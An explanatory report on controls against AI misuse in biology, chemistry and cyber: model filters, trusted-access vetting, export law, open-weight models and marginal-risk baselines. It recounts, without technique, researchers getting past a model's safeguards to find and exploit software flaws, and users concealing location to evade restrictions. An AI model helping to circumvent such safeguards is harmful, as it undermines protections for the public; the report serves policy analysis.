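The filters seem to have little effect on most users. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific computing, and attributes the difference to the filters. The gap was larger on a coding test of the previous versions, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Programming and hacking overlap, so a cyber filter sometimes interrupts ordinary programming.

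### Who checks the customers

Laboratories that hold select agents and companies that sell DNA also vet people, and the differences are mostly in who does the vetting and who oversees it.

| | Select agents | DNA customers under NSTM-6 | Claude Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Two federal agencies, after FBI checks | The supplier | Anthropic, in consultation with the US government |
| What the applicant must show | A clean record for each person, and a secure laboratory | Identity and, for sequences of concern, a legitimate use | Beneficial work in cybersecurity or the life sciences |
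| Who checks the checker | Congress and its auditor, GAO | NIST, partly through test orders | Nobody with a legal duty to do so |
| Main penalty for abuse | Prosecution | Refusal of the order and a possible report to the FBI | Loss of access |

Anthropic cannot search the FBI's records, just as chemical companies could not search the terrorist watchlist themselves. It also has a commercial interest in approving customers, though a serious misuse of Mythos would harm it far more than one lost sale. The government has had an informal say in which customers are admitted. Anthropic developed the life sciences programme with the government, and at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations while it coordinated with officials on admitting others.

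OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers signs of good governance and safety, including an institution's biosafety and security controls. Access to the model therefore depends partly on laboratory controls, which are not part of most companies' thresholds.

Government inspectors also have conflicts of interest. GAO found in 2017 that the select agent programme was not fully independent, because its parent agencies ran some of the laboratories it inspected. That finding became public because GAO had the power to investigate, but no equivalent body can require Anthropic or OpenAI to show whom they admitted and why. A better background check would also not stop a trusted insider, and the FBI believes the 2001 anthrax attacker was one.

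### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Three days later, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, the US Commerce Department directed the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to both. The directive took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

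The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor failure because several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

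If that is right, the marginal risk from this jailbreak was close to zero. However, the tests came from the company that wanted its products back, and Anthropic's 2023 policy had excluded rivals' models from the baseline. The comparison is still the right way to decide whether this failure was an emergency, but it is less useful for deciding how cautious the government should be about the next jailbreak, which might expose abilities that no other model has.

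Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also raises more false alarms in routine programming. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

The dispute was harder to settle because there was no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task it unlocks, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily others could obtain the technique. The Amazon case would presumably have scored low on the first measure. A shared scale would have given officials and the company a common basis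 for their argument, though the government would still have had to decide what score justifies a withdrawal.

### When information is an export

American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. Under the Commerce Department's rules, revealing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country (a *deemed export*), even if it happens in the United States. An employer may therefore need a licence before a foreign engineer on its staff can read certain designs. Published information is generally exempt, as it is under the chemical export controls.

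The government has tried to control software this way before. In the 1990s it required licences to export strong encryption, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges decided.

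In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export licensing to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Export law suits weights fairly well because they are a file that somebody can carry away. The June 2026 directive went further by restricting access to a running model, whose weights never leave the developer's computers. In advisory opinions since 2009, the Commerce Department had generally distinguished running software for a customer from exporting it.

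One could argue instead that the model's answer is the export. A model that explains a controlled technology to a foreign user does much the same thing as an engineer who explains it. But an engineer's employer knows roughly what the engineer knows, while nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might reveal. A rule based on the content of answers would require judging each answer, and a rule based on access, like the June directive, also blocks harmless uses such as help with a spreadsheet. The directive lasted 18 days, which was too short for the courts to settle the question.

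### A voluntary framework and the licensing argument

On 2 June, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials could use that time to test what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. The order also set up a clearinghouse through which agencies handle software flaws.

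Under this approach, Anthropic promises early access to both the model and its safeguards, staff to work with the government's testers, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. The testers include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new filters and agreed that both were extremely strong.

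The order states that it does not require licensing, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), from the legal publication Lawfare, concludes that the result is licensing in practice. It argues that a company breaks no law by releasing a model without approval, but now knows that the government can make it withdraw the model within days. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Anthropic waited for official approval before restoring Mythos 5 to American customers.

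The pre-release framework resembles a licence in the power it gives officials, but much less in its procedure. An applicant for a chemical export licence can look up the controlled items, knows which office decides, and has a set process for challenging a refusal. Developers have much less information about the pre-release framework, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. A developer could do everything officials asked before a release and still not know what would make them act afterwards. Supporters can fairly reply that 30 days of testing is a small burden compared with the possible harm, and that a flexible arrangement can keep up with models that change every few months.

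### Models that anyone can download

Filters, account checks and trusted access all depend on the developer running the model, so none of them applies to an open-weight model on a user's own machine. The user can also retrain the model, so the refusals the developer trained into it may not last. Export law does little to restrict open models, since it generally exempts published information, and the 2025 rule on model weights left them out.

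A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, so it has to judge the risk beforehand. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of the larger one to be as dangerous in biology and cybersecurity as its researchers could make it. That version still did not reach the High level, so OpenAI released the models. This is a sensible test, but the result holds only for the training methods and computing power that OpenAI tried. Better methods could later make the published model more dangerous.

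Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the data for a small language model. The model resisted extensive later training on such text, and its general ability did not decline. It could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, so the method works better against a person who lacks the information than against one who has it and needs help applying it.

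American companies' safeguards don't apply to developers in other countries. If a freely available model matches last year's closed one, the closed model's filters can only delay misuse. That delay is useful only if governments, DNA suppliers and software makers act during it.

### Biological tools and RAND's "if-then" proposal

Specialised biological AI tools are also largely outside these controls. They predict protein structures, propose new proteins or model whole genomes. University groups and research institutes publish many of them for other scientists to download. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, that more than 60% of those were fully open source, and that only 3% of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards.

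Laws based on computing power tend to miss biological models. Evo 2, a large genome model released in 2025, took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train, about a fiftieth of the threshold in California's law. As a safeguard of their own, its makers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data.

Most of these tools require some expertise, which limits who can misuse them, but AI agents are weakening that barrier. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source protein design tools, and nearly half of its designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. The tasks were medical research, but the results show that a general model can operate specialised software well. Filters on a closed general model can therefore restrict the use of open tools by people who rely on that model to run them.

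RAND has put forward two sets of proposals. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes one of them, an August report that recommended nine measures, including tiered access to the biological data most open to misuse. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, said that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed" and was more worried about open tools and data than about those that drug companies already keep private.

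In December, *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026) proposed an "if-then" framework that links specific hazardous capabilities to responses chosen in advance. The framework also includes steps policymakers can take to prepare before a tool reaches a threshold. The paper argues that no existing mechanism ties protections to particular advances in these tools, and that governments respond too slowly. In an invented example, if tests showed that a new kind of design tool could defeat current DNA screening, suppliers would have to move to a stricter screening standard by a set date.

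Participants in the workshops described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly favoured frameworks of this kind, and wanted specific, measurable signs of danger instead of broad scenarios. In 2025 the National Academies had recommended a related strategy that covers data as well as models. Under it, officials should start testing for a dangerous ability when somebody collects a dataset that could teach it to a model. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* builds on an earlier index that rated tools for their risk of misuse.

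Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy was also a set of if-then rules, and the company loosened them when the evidence about thresholds proved ambiguous. RAND's rules could face the same problem. Some makers have also already given their tools away, so restricting a tool may come too late. The more reliable responses would act on something a government can still control, such as DNA orders, research funding or access to unpublished data.

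### Lost research and company discretion

Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that researchers complained about the filters as soon as Fable 5 appeared. Anthropic was promoting the model for drug discovery while diverting many biology and chemistry questions to a weaker one. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered up to $50,000 in credits per project, but still limited researchers in those two fields to the company's Opus models.

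Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the filters. In August it rewrote the biology classifier's rules, which cut fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The change mainly helped patients, students and doctors. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked until researchers could obtain trusted access, which will probably be easiest for large institutions with compliance staff. It is hard to estimate how much research the filters prevented, because nobody records the experiments that scientists did not attempt.

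The objection about discretion is harder to answer. A private company decides which scientists may use what may be the best available tool, and some applicants may work for its competitors. Anthropic can point out that it notices misuse first and changes its filters in weeks, while the EU took years to tighten its law on explosives precursors. Competition also helps a little, since a laboratory that one company rejects can apply to another. June's events are also a reason not to leave everything to officials. Officials ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, which in practice meant shutting out every user, because of a jailbreak that, by the company's account, gave an attacker nothing new.

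Anthropic wants "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers, with a transparent process for government involvement in releases. Such a law could also cover admission to trusted access. A laboratory that Anthropic refuses can appeal only to the company, whereas the responsible federal department hears appeals over refused select agent registrations.

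## Where AI help adds risk beyond existing controls

A filter on a model, a background check at a laboratory and a supplier's refusal can each stop the same attack, so the value of any one of them depends on the others. A model's marginal risk is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, holding all other controls fixed. Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage a success would cause.

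### The arithmetic of marginal risk

Suppose an attack requires knowledge, materials and skill, and a typical attacker has a 0.2 chance of having the knowledge, 0.1 of having the materials and 0.1 of having the skill. The probabilities in this example are invented. If the three requirements are independent, the chance of meeting all of them is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002, or one in 500. An AI model that raises the chance of having the knowledge to 0.6 raises the chance of meeting all three requirements to 0.006.

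If stricter licensing cuts the chance of obtaining the materials from 0.1 to 0.02, the attacker's chance of success is 0.0004 without the model and 0.0012 with it. The model still triples the chance, but it adds 0.0008 instead of 0.004. With ten attempts a year and 1,000 deaths from each successful attack, the model would add 40 expected deaths a year under the looser licensing and eight under the stricter.

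Uplift studies usually report something like the ratio, which is the same in both cases. A government deciding how worried to be needs the difference, which it cannot calculate without knowing how well its other controls work.

Better advice also makes material controls more valuable. In the example, stricter licensing lowers the chance of success by 0.0016 without the model and by 0.0048 with it. A government that let its chemical or DNA controls lapse while models were improving would therefore lose more protection than if it had done so a few years earlier.

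A model that helps only with knowledge can multiply this attacker's chance of success by at most five, because the chance of having the knowledge cannot exceed 1.

### When the requirements are linked

Multiplying the three chances is correct only if they are independent, and often they are not. A microbiologist is likely to have the training, a laboratory and an account with suppliers, while most other people have none of these. The table uses the same invented numbers to show how much this can matter.

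| Assumption | Without the model | With the model | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent requirements | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Independent, with stricter control of materials | 0.0004 | 0.0012 | 0.0008 |
| Independent, and the model also doubles the chance of having the skill | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| The same tenth of attackers have both materials and skill | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| That tenth also have the knowledge already | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

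In the fourth row, the people who can get the materials are the same people who have the skill, and the model adds ten times as much risk as in the first row. In the last row, these people need no advice, so the model adds no risk, even though the total risk is highest there. Averaging the added risk over all attackers can therefore give an estimate that is far too low or far too high.

A model may also help with more than one requirement. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) reports that many of the experts interviewed did not think any single technical barrier stops every attempt. Removing one barrier matters less if the others are strong, but removing several can multiply the effect. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) warns that testing a general AI system and a specialised biological tool separately may miss what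 they can do together.

AI help may also change the number of attempts, because people who would never have tried might do so if success looked more likely, and those who fail can try again. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats chemical and biological misuse as a linear chain of events, which suits traditional methods of risk analysis. Chin considers those methods less suitable for systems with feedback loops, in which small failures can interact and grow. A chain describes one attack reasonably well, but it describes less well several years in which attackers, suppliers and AI developers react to one another.

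### Estimates by experts

Righetti applied this kind of calculation to attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people. The scenario assumes that AI enables another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them produce a satisfactory plan. Without new protections, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

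These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the central estimate without AI. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work expected a smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%. The estimates also depend on an ability that nobody has demonstrated. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no significant increase in the number of novices who completed its central tasks, although it tested only models from mid-2025.

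The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a larger survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters on human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of one in 2028 at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers.

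These experts judged that the same AI ability would add 0.95 percentage points of risk without screening and model safeguards, and 0.1 points with them. This is the strongest available support for considering model safeguards and material controls together, though it rests on opinion rather than measurement. The published medians also do not show how much each protection contributed to the reduction.

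Another weakness of the survey is that most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.5% if AI reached that level. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore imply a 1.5% risk for 2028, five times their baseline. But the test is a written one, and the experts may have assumed that a model with such a score would help people in the laboratory much more than models of that period did. Events will not soon show whether the risk is that high, because even at 1.5% a year, more than 98 years in 100 would pass without such an epidemic.

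### Novices

A model is likely to multiply novices' chance of success the most, because they start with so little. Material controls also hinder novices the most, because they have no registered laboratory, no professional reason to order a dangerous sequence and no biosafety officer to vouch for the purchase. A model can explain what a supplier will ask, but it cannot provide a genuine employer or a record of published research.

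Better advice becomes dangerous only if a novice can both obtain the materials and do the hands-on work. It is still a concern because far more people have some scientific education than have trained as virologists, so even a tiny chance of success per person could add up if enough of them wanted to cause harm. Very few seem to want to, but estimates of the risk depend heavily on the actual number.

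For cyberattacks, a novice faces no comparable control on materials, so more of the model's help translates directly into risk.

### Trained scientists with lawful access

Controls on materials are meant to give qualified scientists access, because medical research would stop otherwise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a scientist has a 0.8 chance of having the knowledge, a 0.9 chance of getting the materials and a 0.5 chance of having the skill, which gives a 0.36 chance of success. A model that raises the chance for skill to 0.6 raises the chance of success to 0.432. This is only 1.2 times the original chance, but the increase of 0.072 equals the combined increase for 18 of the novices in the first example. An uplift study would find almost no effect, even though the effect on an actual attack could be large.

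Scientists are still subject to controls on the person and the project, including background checks, inventories, institutional review, funding rules and the attention of colleagues. In the United States, these controls vary in force. According to the Congressional Research Service, no single federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties beyond the select agent programme, which covers only certain agents and toxins. Oversight of other work combines federal law, guidance and self-governance. All these controls depend on someone noticing that a qualified person intends harm.

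Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could have supported weapons development. Three involved viruses and two toxins. Anthropic believes that no private company had previously published such evidence from its own platform.

The filters had mixed results. In the first case, they blocked the requests that prompted the investigation. In the second, they confined a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data, planning and design. In the third, the newer Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The filters did little to hinder the two toxin projects. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, but these users were professionals studying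 new compounds that might become medicines or poisons.

Newspapers reported the cases under headlines such as The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic made a narrower claim. It called the people involved working scientists and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger.

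Several facts look suspicious but have innocent explanations. The users hid where they were, but Anthropic does not offer its models in the regions concerned, so anyone there who wanted to use Claude for any purpose had to conceal their location. One project was to take place at a military research institute, but such institutes also develop vaccines and treatments, which the Biological Weapons Convention permits. One researcher told Claude to keep the identities of toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports, which scientists may do to protect an unpublished discovery.

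Knowing a scientist's intentions might not show whether their work will contribute to a weapon. Anthropic points out that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. An honest researcher can contribute to a weapon unknowingly, and an AI company sees only part of what that researcher knows.

The five cases are also ones that Anthropic chose as notable examples. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are good evidence that scientists at such institutions want American models enough to evade the restrictions, but Anthropic does not treat them as evidence that an attack is near. They are weak evidence about marginal risk, because nobody knows what these scientists would have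 achieved without Claude. The scientists already had training and institutional support, and some of Claude's help was editing.

Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only through trusted access, because filters based only on a request's wording cannot reliably separate harmful purposes from beneficial ones. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, reach a similar conclusion and propose three tiers of customer checks, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. They argue that content filtering is poorly suited to biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do.

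DNA screening has for years been weaker at checking customers' intent than at checking what they order. Edward You, who represented the FBI when the government drafted its 2010 screening guidance, writes in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the drafters wanted to know what customers were ordering and with what intent. They developed lists and screens for the first question but did much less about the second. In hindsight, he would have invited people who understand logistics and the relationships between customers and vendors.

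Customer checks would help, but the five cases show their limits. A credential check would have confirmed that these were real scientists at real institutions. Anthropic would have turned them away because of where they worked, a judgement about governments rather than the purpose of a particular experiment. Refusing users on that basis would also exclude the many scientists in the same countries who do harmless research. Monitoring approved users over time may reveal more than the initial check, but it would reduce their privacy.

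### States

A government issues its own licences, so domestic controls on materials do not restrain it. It can build laboratories, train staff and keep the work secret. Pacific Forum, a policy institute, notes that legitimate pharmaceutical and medical research can conceal a biological weapons programme, which makes a state's capabilities and intentions hard to assess.

Export licences still apply to a state that needs foreign chemicals or equipment, and chemical weapons inspectors may visit declared plants. Beyond those, the main restraints are political: the chemical and biological weapons treaties, the risk of being found out, and the fear of retaliation or of a disease spreading back to the country that released it. An AI model changes none of these directly, but it could reduce the fear of a disease spreading back if it helped a government develop a weapon the government believed it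 could control.

How much a state would gain from AI also varies greatly. The Soviet Union ran an enormous weapons programme without AI, so a similar power might gain mainly speed. A poorer state with few specialists could gain more if a model replaced experts it could not get with money alone. This is the concern behind Anthropic's novel weapons threshold, although the current wording does not mention states.

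*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of biological weapons or will do so within two to three years. They saw the main danger as lower barriers for less skilled attackers and states. The survey shows expert concern, but it does not measure how much a state would gain from AI.

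Keeping models from a capable state is also harder than keeping them from an individual. A government can use open-weight models, develop its own or try to steal the weights of a closed one. Model safeguards therefore delay states more than they stop them, so preventing misuse by states has to depend mostly on diplomacy, intelligence and export controls.

### Which barrier matters most

Researchers who stress practical barriers believe that the need for skill and materials will continue to stop most attackers, even if the knowledge becomes very easy to get. Their best evidence is Hong and colleagues' trial and Chan and colleagues' review. On this view, better plans in a test show improvement in what was already the easiest part of an attack.

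Others think AI is also weakening the practical barriers. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers this the most immediate misuse risk because language models and open biological tools can help users solve laboratory problems and partly replace knowledge that once took decades to acquire. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. It adds that screening DNA against databases of known pathogens and toxins is increasingly insufficient.

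The two sides are partly describing different stages of an attack. The Commission's trials concern written plans, and a better plan may not improve the work in the lab. The real disagreement is about whether models will raise practical skill as they have raised knowledge. In the invented example, perfect knowledge alone makes success five times as likely. If the model also raised skill from 0.1 to 0.5, success would become 25 times as likely.

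The evidence so far favours the first group on what novices could do with the models of 2025. It is much less informative about current models, which are far more capable and can work with images, specialised software and automated equipment. Participants at a meeting of experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned that tacit knowledge is one of the things that make uplift hard to quantify. If nobody can measure how much hands-on experience matters, neither group can be sure whether a lack of it is still a barrier.

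A different response is to put less effort into this question and more into screening, detection and vaccines. Owens notes that the RAND report of August 2026 treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, since an attacker who expects a quick and effective response has less to gain. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a strategy covering prevention, early detection, tracing an attack to its source, emergency response and recovery. You argues that experts should give at least as much attention to how AI can improve biosecurity as to how AI threatens it.

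Screening lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, while detection and vaccines limit the damage if it does. If detection and vaccines halved the deaths from a successful attack, the 40 expected deaths that the model added in the first example would fall to 20. The halving would apply whether the attacker was a novice or a government, and whichever model the attacker had used. They also help against natural epidemics, so the money spent on them would not be wasted if the fears about AI proved exaggerated.

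This argument is strong for pathogens that spread. It is weaker for toxic chemicals, which can injure people before any public health system could respond, and it does not apply to cyberattacks, where the equivalent defence is faster repair. Vaccines and detection networks also take years to build, and deterrence works only on attackers who weigh their chances. The forecasters' figures suggest that screening and model safeguards could help substantially and take effect sooner. Most participants in these debates want several layers of protection and disagree mainly about which should get more funding next.

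### The moving baseline

All these calculations compare the world with a model to the world without it, which now contains many other models. Google's weapons threshold compares a model with having no generative AI, but when the company then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk.

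Google is not the only developer to refer to competitors' models as a baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that six developers' policies did so, openly or by implication. OpenAI's framework sets the most detailed conditions. The company may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker protections. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

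The argument for this approach is that developers should not block help an attacker can already get elsewhere, because doing so inconveniences honest users without making anyone safer. Google adds that some protections work for society only if all relevant companies adopt them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to open-weight models and recommends lighter measures for those well below the capabilities of leading closed models. It concedes that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with such baselines, and that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm may follow.

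Small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose a company accepts any release that raises total risk by less than 10% over what is already available, and every release raises it by 5%. Each release passes, but after 20 of them total risk is about 2.65 times what it was at the start. If the company instead measured risk against a baseline fixed at the start, the second release would fail, because two increases of 5% compound to 10.25%.

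A developer could also satisfy the rule by dividing one large step into several small ones. *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, raises this objection and notes that ten companies each adding 1% of risk a month would together add about 10%. The post concedes that a simple estimate of one developer's share of the risk can be too high, because a second rogue AI system adds little if either one would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and because developers that use similar technology may all turn out to be safe or unsafe together. The best argument for the moving baseline is a similar point about misuse. A second model that gives the same help to the same people may add almost no risk, but only if the two models are interchangeable.

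Williams and colleagues question whether they are. An attacker may not know that a less protected model exists, or may find it harder to use than a famous one. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone. A developer must also judge a competitor's abilities and safeguards from the outside, and Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4 that it can be hard to tell whether even one's own model has crossed a threshold. Competitive pressure makes developers more likely to err in the direction that suits them. Williams and colleagues warn that one careless company could then set the standard for everyone.

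*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most mature safety-critical industries judge risk against set criteria and a stable baseline. European transport regulation does use a relative test, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But in American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. An airline could not use a competitor's crash as grounds to relax that limit. AI developers have no comparable figure, partly because they have far less data on failures.

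The alternative is a fixed baseline, such as the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's High threshold. A fixed baseline keeps small increases in risk from accumulating unnoticed, but a company that withheld a model on this basis might not reduce risk at all if several equivalent models were already public.

A developer can report both figures, since the fixed baseline is better for deciding whether total risk has become unacceptable, and the moving baseline is better for deciding whether withholding a particular model would help. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which baseline they are using, and that they prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. If many small releases have made the total too high, no company can reduce it alone. Reducing it requires agreement among developers or action by governments,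 including better controls on materials.

The choice of baseline matters more for open-weight models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers must not justify a new open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one. A developer could not withdraw the new model if the comparison turned out to be wrong, and developers using a moving baseline would count that model's abilities as already available when assessing every later release.
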